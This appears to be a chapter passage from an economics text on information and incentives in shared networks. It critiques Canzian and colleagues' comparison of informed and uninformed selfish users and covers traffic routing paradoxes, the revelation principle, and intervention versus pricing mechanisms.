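A high type gains from information because he can use the line heavily when it is free, and because other high types use it less when it isn't. A low type loses because informed high types use the capacity he leaves free, which delays him. So at the interim stage, high types would vote for informing everyone and low types would vote against it.

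Before anyone knows his type, a user on a line of four would slightly prefer that everyone be informed. On a line of five, the averages are 1.53 and 1.55, and he would slightly prefer that nobody be informed. The manager starts to favour ignorance at four users and the average user at five, so they disagree at four, though by very little.

These are votes on a rule for everybody. If instead one user secretly learns the other three users' types while they remain uninformed, his payoff rises from 1.76 to 1.98 if he is a high type and from 2.09 to 2.11 if he is a low type. As in Neyman's argument, he cannot lose, because the others do not change their behaviour.

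A user may also care whether the others learn his type. If the other three know his type but not one another's, and he knows that they know, a high type gets 2.36 and a low type gets 1.82. A high type wants the others to know his type because they then leave him more room, while a low type would rather they didn't. A user who decided before learning his own type would agree to let the others know it, since that raises his average from 1.92 to 2.09. Likewise, the firm that chooses output would commit in advance to disclosing its cost.

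If users could prove their types, high types would do so, and anyone who kept silent would reveal that they were a low type. Everyone would then be informed, which is the worse outcome for the manager when there are four users.

### Two weak points in the comparison

The manager's preference for uninformed users depends on how a user values an overloaded line. Canzian and colleagues set the manager's payoff to zero when the line is overloaded, but their formula for the rates uninformed users choose lets a user's payoff fall below zero, and further below the more he sends. This makes users cautious. Yet the payoff is supposed to be speed divided by delay, which approaches zero as the delay grows without limit and never becomes negative.

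If users also count an overloaded line as zero, the manager no longer gains from their ignorance, whether she has four users or eight. With four users, a high type stops worrying about how bad it would be if all four were high types, so he sends 1.40 instead of 1.33. The manager's average payoff falls from 1.91 to 1.82, below the 1.86 she gets from informed users. With eight users, it falls from 0.99 to 0.84 at best (assuming users of the same type behave alike), compared with 0.85 from informed users.

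The comparison also depends on the unit of measurement. A high type's payoff is a rate times a spare capacity, so it is in squared megabits per second, while a low type's is in megabits per second to the power 1.1. Switching to kilobits changes nobody's behaviour, but it multiplies the manager's payoff by a million when all users are high types and by only about 2,000 when all are low types. The cases with many high types, where informed users do better, then dominate her average payoff. With four users, that average is about 169,000 if they are informed and 90,000 if they aren't. If rates are instead measured as fractions of the line's capacity, uninformed users do better even when there are only two.

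The threshold of "more than three users" is therefore only a result of choosing megabits as the unit. The averages over the two types of user also depend on that choice, but comparisons within one type do not.

One way to avoid this problem is to score each case as a share of what compliant users would have achieved in it, since that share is the same in any unit. With four users, informed users reach 71 percent on average and uninformed users 70 percent. With eight, the figures are 46 and 48 percent. So uninformed users still tend to do better in larger groups, but only slightly, and only when users fear overload. If users count overload as zero, informed users do better at both sizes, with 71 percent against 65 for four users and 46 against 40 for eight.

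I would not put much weight on the paper's numerical result, but the pattern behind it is more solid. Informed selfish users use more of the line when it is empty and less when it is full. Whether the manager gains from preventing both responses depends on how often each happens and how much she minds congestion.

### The appeal to the two classic papers

Canzian and colleagues explain their result by saying that agents prefer to exchange less information as their goals diverge, and that each extra user moves the manager's goal further from any one user's.

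Selfishness does reduce the manager's payoff more as users are added. Informed users give her 93 percent of the compliant payoff when there are two of them, 72 percent when there are four and 47 percent when there are eight. With uninformed users the share also falls, from 91 percent to 75 and then 55. Diverging goals explain why both groups fall short of what compliant users would achieve, but not why one falls short by less than the other.

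Changing the unit from megabits to kilobits reverses the manager's ranking, even though every user's goal and choices stay the same. The ranking therefore can't measure how far apart the goals are.

The comparison also doesn't show what anyone prefers to exchange, because the paper measures only the manager's payoff. The journal version, *Intervention with Complete and Incomplete Information* (Canzian, Xiao and colleagues, 2013), describes the two cases only as users without private information and users with it. Each user would like to learn about the others. A high type would also like the others to learn about him, so only the low type has something to hide.

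In Crawford and Sobel's model, information is lost because the receiver can't trust the sender, but on the shared line nobody sends a message that could be doubted. The informed users simply know each other's types, and the model doesn't specify how they learned them. If they had to tell each other, credibility would matter, because a low type would want to pass for a high one, but the paper's comparison doesn't include that case.

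Holmström's model is a little closer, because not knowing that the line is empty restrains the users, much as a cap restrains an agent. But Holmström's principal chooses the cap to suit her own aims, while the manager sets no limit on anyone's rate. Users who don't know that the line is full also send faster than they would if they knew, and no sensible cap would have that effect.

The duopolists are a closer comparison, because their outputs are also strategic substitutes. For them too, the value of information depended on how the others would respond to it, and firms with directly opposed interests sometimes gained by sharing. Onlookers could rank the outcomes differently from the firms, as customers did when demand was uncertain. The manager is also an onlooker who can rank outcomes differently from her users, although she cares about everyone's interests.

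Su and van der Schaar's results also suggest that how the users respond matters more than how much they know. They studied users who form beliefs about how the others will react to a change in their own rate, and who act selfishly on those beliefs. If the users start with suitable beliefs, they can settle on efficient rates without exchanging any messages. A user who expects the others to send more whenever he does has a selfish reason to hold back. He doesn't need to know their types, but he must somehow acquire the right beliefs.

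### Drivers who learn of another road

Road traffic offers an independent check, because drivers who share a road also slow each other down. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) asked in *Informational Braess' Paradox* whether drivers' trips can get longer after a navigation service tells them about more roads. The title refers to Dietrich Braess, who showed in 1968 that adding a road to a network can slow everyone down.

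In one of their examples, two groups of drivers travel from the same origin to the same destination. They can take a direct road or go through a junction. Two roads lead to the junction and two lead on from it. In the table, *x* is the amount of traffic on a road, and the times are in arbitrary units.

| Road | Travel time | Known to group 1 | Known to group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | *x* | Yes | Yes |
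| To the junction, road A | *x*/2 | Not at first | Yes |
| To the junction, road B | *x* + 0.75 | Yes | No |
| From the junction, road C | 4*x*/3 | Yes | No |
| From the junction, road D | 2 | No | Yes |

Group 1 has 3.25 units of traffic and group 2 has 1. At first, group 2 uses A and D, with a travel time of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. In group 1, 2.5 units use the direct road and 0.75 use B and C, and both routes also have a travel time of 2.5. No driver can save time by switching to another route he knows.

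Then group 1 learns about road A. It is faster than B, so those who go through the junction now take A and C. This slows A down for group 2, whose drivers all move to the direct road. That slows the direct road, which sends more of group 1 through the junction. Traffic settles with 1.5 units of group 1 on A and C, and the other 1.75 on the direct road with all of group 2. Every trip now takes 2.75, which is 10 percent longer than before, even for the drivers who received the information.

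A driver who alone learned about A would have saved 1.0 on his usual trip, because A and C together took 1.5 before the change. Similarly, information helps a low type on the shared line if he alone gets it, but hurts the low types when everyone gets it and adjusts.

The drivers learn about an additional option, while the network users learn about each other's needs. Acemoglu and colleagues also set a stricter test, since their paradox requires the newly informed group itself to end up worse off. With four users on the shared line, the low types do end up worse off, but the high types gain from information on average.

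Acemoglu and colleagues showed that learning about more roads can never lengthen the trips of the drivers who learn if every route in the network has at least one stretch of road that no other route uses, or if the network is a chain of such networks joined end to end. It may still lengthen other people's trips. In any other network, it can lengthen the learners' own trips for some travel times on the roads. They note that few real road networks meet this condition, and conclude that navigation services may make traffic worse.

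The theorem shows that harmful travel times exist for a given layout, but not how common they are. When only one group lacks full knowledge of the roads and the service then provides it, the paradox can occur only if the layout lets two routes run along the same road in opposite directions. *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* (2019) finds that ring-shaped networks are also immune, and that every network is immune under a simple alternative definition of performance.

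Most navigation services also report how busy the known roads are, which is closer to what the informed network users know. *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2018) studies drivers who subscribe to traffic services of different accuracy. Having the better service can help a driver, make no difference or do harm, depending on how many others subscribe to each service. If one group has no information, the advantage of being informed shrinks as the informed group grows. An earlier simulation by Hani Mahmassani and R. Jayakrishnan produced a similar result.

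Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2020), in *The Value of Information in Selfish Routing*, strengthen the evidence from Canzian and colleagues' example that ignorance can be harmless in data networks. They studied internet users who choose the paths their data take and may or may not know how loaded each path is. They compared the total cost of selfish choices with the lowest cost a central planner could achieve, a ratio known as the price of anarchy. Less information about loads tended to lower this ratio, almost to the optimum. They also found that how much selfishness raises costs depends on whether the costs are measured for the users or for the network operators, so an operator's preference for less informed users is not evidence that the users share it.

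## A network manager who asks selfish users to report their needs

The manager of the shared line did nothing in the comparison of informed and uninformed users. In the main part of the same paper, Canzian and colleagues let her collect reports, recommend rates and punish users who send too much. As before, a user of type *t* who sends at rate *d* gets a payoff of *d*ᵗ times the spare capacity.

### Five stages and a threat

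The interaction has five stages:

1. The manager announces how she will respond to every possible set of reports and rates.
2. Each user reports his type, truthfully or not.
3. She recommends a rate to each user.
4. Each user sends at whatever rate he likes.
5. A device measures the rates. If users exceed their recommended rates, it sends traffic of its own down the line, which delays everyone.

The last stage is called intervention. *Intervention Mechanism Design for Networks With Selfish Users* (Park and van der Schaar, 2010) developed it as a general method for networks whose manager can observe the users and affect the service they get.

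Suppose all four users are high types (*t* = 1) and the manager knows it. She recommends 0.625 megabits per second to each, which leaves 2.5 of the line's 5 megabits per second spare and gives each user a payoff of 1.56. If one user sends 0.1 more and the device does not respond, his payoff rises to 1.74. If the device responds by sending 0.3, his payoff falls to 1.52, so he keeps to the recommended rate.

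Canzian and colleagues prove that, with *n* users, the device must send at least *n* − 1 units for every unit of excess. At that minimum, each extra unit a user sends takes up *n* units of capacity, so he weighs congestion against his own speed as the manager does. A device that can send about 4.5 megabits per second, or 91 percent of the line's capacity, is enough for any mix of user types.

If the threat works, the device never sends anything. But the manager must be committed to carrying out the threat. Once users have sent too much, flooding the line only makes things worse for her, so she would leave the device off if she could reconsider. The users would foresee this and ignore the threat. An owner who caps the engineer's warehouse needs the same kind of commitment.

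If the manager and the users all know everyone's type, the threat alone is enough to give her the payoff she would get from compliant users. With eight users, it raises her average payoff from 0.85 to 1.79. This removes the benefit of ignorance, because a manager who can threaten users never does better when they have private information than when they have none.

### How far the goals diverge

Suppose everyone sends at the manager's preferred rates and one user of type *t* considers sending more. If there were no threat, his best rate would be

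$$\frac{n+t}{1+t}$$

times the one she gave him. The ratio grows with *n* because only she counts the delay he causes the others. His payoff at that rate, divided by his payoff from obeying, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{n+t}{1+t}\right)^{1+t}.$$

| Users | High type: wanted rate / assigned rate | High type: gain from taking it | Low type: wanted rate / assigned rate | Low type: gain from taking it |
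|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 13% | 1.9 | 2% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 56% | 3.7 | 6% |
| 8 | 4.5 | 153% | 7.4 | 12% |

Canzian and colleagues were therefore right that each extra user moves the manager's goal further from any one user's. But the two measures rank the types differently. A low type (*t* = 0.1) wants to exceed his rate by a larger factor than a high type does, although exceeding it matters much less to him.

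### Why truthful mechanisms are enough

When the manager doesn't know the users' types, she has to get them from the users. She could choose any language for the reports and any rule for her replies, but the revelation principle lets her limit the search for the best scheme to truthful mechanisms, in which users report their types honestly and obey her recommendations. For any equilibrium of any scheme, there is a truthful mechanism with the same outcome.

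Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, sketches the proof. Suppose that under some scheme low types claim to be high and then send half of what the manager recommends. She can replace it with a scheme in which they admit to being low and she recommends half of what she would have recommended had they claimed to be high. If a user could gain by lying under the new scheme, he could have gained under the old one by behaving like a user of the other type, so the users' behavior under the old scheme would not have been an equilibrium.

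The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) traces the first version of the revelation principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973. Several economists then extended it independently, including Holmström in 1977, and Roger Myerson gave it its most general form. The principle requires someone who will apply a fixed rule to the reports. The owner who hears her engineer's advice has no such rule, so she can't rely on the principle to get honest reports.

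It also doesn't guarantee anyone the ideal outcome. In Myerson's example, a seller values an object at either $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20, with all four combinations equally likely. If the buyer reports a higher value than the seller, a mediator proposes the price halfway between the two. A seller who values the object at $0 expects a profit of $30 if he reports that value and $45 if he claims $80.

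To get the seller and buyer to report honestly, the mediator has to let some good trades fail. Under the best plan that treats both sides alike, a seller who values the item at $0 and a buyer who values it at $100 always trade, at $50. If only one of them is that eager to trade, they trade five times in six, at a price that leaves the other with no gain.

Even this plan works only if each trader reports before learning what the other reported. A seller at $0 who had already heard the buyer report $100 would expect about $67 from lying and $50 from honesty.

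### Why users overstate their needs

Suppose the manager assigns her ideal rates based on the reports, and the device makes users keep to them. A user can still get a higher rate by claiming a higher type, and the manager will also lower everyone else's rate to make room for his.

The others' traffic and the spare capacity shrink in the same proportion, so the spare capacity is always a fixed share of what he leaves unused. With a rate of *d*, his payoff is therefore proportional to *d*ᵗ(5 − *d*), and his favourite rate is

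$$\frac{5t}{1+t}.$$

A user's favourite speed is what he would send if he had the line to himself. For a low type it is 0.45, however many users there are. With two users, if the other is a high type, a low type gets 0.16 by being honest and 1.25 by claiming to be high, which is far more than he wants at that level of delay. With eight users, if four of the others are high types, he gets 0.04 by being honest and 0.38 by claiming to be high, which is close to his favourite.

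The table gives a low type's expected payoff if the others are honest and each is equally likely to be of either type.

| Users | If he is honest | If he claims to be high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.30 | 2.97 |
| 3 | 2.967 | 2.990 |
| 4 | 2.79 | 2.97 |
| 8 | 2.47 | 2.86 |

High types never gain by claiming to be low. The ideal outcome therefore looks possible with two users and impossible with three or more.

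Canzian and colleagues state that it is also possible with three users, but their own condition doesn't support this. It requires that a low type would not gain from lying even if he knew the others' types. In this network, that holds if the number of users plus the sum of the others' types is at most about 3.77. With two users, this total is at most 3. With three, it is 3.2 if both others are low types, 4.1 if one is high and 5 if both are high, so the condition fails for three of the four possible combinations of the others' types.

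The condition is stricter than it needs to be, because a user doesn't know the others' types when he reports. However, the table already averages over their possible types, and a user still gains by lying when there are three users. The discrepancy is small, since the liar gains less than 1 percent, and it disappears if at least 59 percent of users are low types.

In that case the manager also benefits when users don't know each other's types. Suppose 60 percent of users are low types and three users share the line. A low type who knows nothing about the other two is just willing to be honest. If he knew that one of them was a high type, he would expect a payoff of 2.89 from honesty and 2.94 from lying, so he would lie. The manager should therefore collect all the reports before she reveals anything about them, as Myerson's mediator does.

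These comparisons assume that a user who lies then sends at the rate the manager gives him. The paper's general definition of a truthful mechanism also covers users who lie and then disobey, but its condition for this network does not, and the device punishes only users who send too much. With two users, a low type could claim to be high, so that the manager holds the other user back, and then send at only 3/11 of the rate she gives him. His expected payoff would be 3.56, compared with 3.30 if he were honest.

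So even with two users, the manager gets both honest reports and her ideal rates only if the device also floods the line when a user sends less than he was told to. The rest of the calculations assume it does.

The gap between the possible types also matters. Canzian and colleagues prove that the ideal outcome is impossible whenever the types lie close enough together, and therefore whenever a type can be any number in a range, because a user who wants a little more speed can claim to be a slightly higher type. With two users, adding a possible type of 0.2 would lead a user of type 0.1 to lie, since it would prefer the rate meant for type 0.2 whatever the other user's type. The manager could make that rate less attractive, but then she would treat users who really are of type 0.2 worse than she would like. For the same reason, an adviser with a fixed bias could be honest about a few widely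 spaced values but not about closely spaced ones.

### What honest reports cost the manager

The best truthful mechanism may be hard to compute, so Canzian and colleagues offer simpler ones. Their general algorithm starts from the ideal rates. Whenever some type would gain by lying, the algorithm raises that type's rates a little and then, if necessary, the other users' rates. They argue that the algorithm must stop, at the latest when everyone sends at the selfish rate for informed users, because nobody can then do better by changing his own rate.

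But a false report also changes what the manager tells the other users to send. With eight users, if four of the others were high types, a low type would still gain from claiming to be high at those selfish rates. So the argument doesn't guarantee honest reports on this line.

The version they designed for this network instead raises the rate given to anyone who claims to be a high type if low types would otherwise gain by making that claim. A low type who lies then gets more speed than he wants and a more crowded line. Vague reports kept the engineer honest in a similar way.

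With eight users, the high types' rates have to rise a lot. If four of the eight are high types, each high type gets about 0.73 instead of 0.40. The manager's average payoff falls from the ideal 1.79 to about 1.44, still well above the 0.99 she gets from uninformed users without any scheme.

The other simple mechanism doesn't use the users' reports. The manager picks one rate for everybody and floods the line if anyone exceeds it. With eight users, the best such rate is 0.21, which gives her a payoff of 1.45. This rate is too low for high types and too high for low types. In the paper's results, this rule does better than the algorithm when there are eight or more users.

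Canzian and colleagues explain that in a large group the manager can predict the proportion of each type fairly well, so the reports matter less. They also found that as users are added, delay stays constant under the single rate but grows almost in proportion to their number under the algorithm. With four users, they varied the share of low types and found that the single rate does best when nearly everyone is the same type. The single rate achieves the ideal if everyone is certain to be a high type.

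Asking users may still be useful in a large group. A manager who collects reports can always ignore them, so the best mechanism with reports can't do worse than the best one without. The single rate beats only this particular algorithm. The manager can also know the proportion of high types without knowing which users they are. With eight users, knowing which users they are would be worth the difference between 1.45 and 1.79 if she could find out without distorting the rates.

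The manager can get most of the benefit with a simple rule that gives 0.52 to every user who claims to be a high type and 0.1 to every user who claims to be a low type, whatever the others report. With eight users, a low type expects a payoff of 2.169 from reporting honestly and 2.164 from claiming to be high. High types strongly prefer the higher rate, so everyone reports honestly. The manager's average payoff is 1.65. She gets about 91 percent of what compliant users would achieve in each case, compared with 81 percent under the single rate.

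The manager doesn't need to collect the reports. She can announce that 0.1 and 0.52 are the only permitted rates and flood the line if anyone sends at another. Each user then reveals his type by the rate he picks. These two rates form a delegation set with a gap, which is useful because a low type would choose a rate between them if he could. A gap was useful for the same reason when demand for the warehouse could take only a few values.

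These two rates are not the best possible scheme, because they don't change with the number of users who need a lot. With eight high types, they leave little of the line free. *Optimal Coordination in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends Myerson's principle and shows that the best mechanism in its model can be computed efficiently, so computational difficulty isn't always a reason to settle for a simple rule.

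### Faulty meters and costly messages

So far the device has measured every rate perfectly. If it sometimes misses an excess, users have more reason to risk one. Suppose flooding reduces a user's payoff to zero and the device never raises a false alarm. To keep a high type at the manager's ideal rate, the device must catch at least 11 percent of excesses with two users, 36 percent with four and 60 percent with eight. The required share rises because each user gains more from disobeying in a larger group.

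False alarms cause a different kind of loss. In *The Theory of Intervention Games for Resource Sharing in Wireless Communications* (Park and van der Schaar, 2011), a manager with a perfect meter never has to carry out her threat. But if every reading can occur whatever the users do, she must sometimes punish obedient users, or her threat would be empty. Park and van der Schaar prove that she then can't reach the ideal unless users would have produced it without a threat. For example, if false alarms make her flood the line 5 percent of the time, she loses 5 percent of her average payoff even when everyone obeys.

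*Intervention with Private Information, Imperfect Monitoring and Costly Communication* (Zorzi, 2013) extends the framework to noisy messages, errors in observing what users do, and costly communication. The designer can still reach the ideal, but only under some conditions. The paper also proposes a simpler mechanism for cases where the best one is hard to construct or run.

The argument that a manager can't lose by asking is weaker when reports take time or capacity to send, because she can ignore the reports but can't recover what users spent sending them. If the reports would improve the rates only slightly, she may do better not to ask. Permitting only two rates has an advantage here, since it requires no messages after the initial announcement.

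### Threats or payments

Network managers can also charge users for the capacity they use. Canzian and colleagues point out that this requires a secure way to collect payments, and that users may be able to avoid paying. But they can't use a flooded line without being affected by the flooding. In *Intervention Mechanism Design for Networks With Selfish Users*, Park and van der Schaar add that a manager who sets prices generally has to know how users value their service, whereas intervention acts on the service directly.

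On the shared line, that advantage helps the manager enforce rates but only partly helps her get honest reports. The device's response of *n* − 1 units works for every type, and she never has to convert anyone's payoff into money. But she still has to know a user's type to decide which rate to enforce, and without money she can discourage false claims only by giving some users worse rates.

A fee could make users report honestly without distorting the rates. With eight users and ideal rates, a low type gains about 0.40 by claiming to be high, while a high type gains about 1.10 by telling the truth instead of claiming to be low. If each point of payoff were worth a dollar to everyone, a 75-cent fee for the higher rate would make both types honest. The manager could then achieve the ideal rates, provided the device still enforced them.

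But suppose a point is worth two dollars to low types and 50 cents to high types. The fee would have to be at least 80 cents to stop low types from overstating their needs and at most 55 cents to keep high types honest, so no fee would work. If the manager didn't know these values, she couldn't tell whether her fee was making users honest or driving high types to understate their needs.

Errors in monitoring can also favour payments. *Pricing and Intervention in Slotted-Aloha* (Canzian, Xiao and colleagues, 2012) compared pricing with intervention on a wireless channel where users compete to transmit. With perfect monitoring, intervention achieved the best possible result. When the measurements contained errors and everyone knew it, pricing did better once the number of users passed a threshold. This is probably because a mistaken charge only moves money from a user to the manager, while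 a mistaken intervention destroys capacity that everyone could have used.
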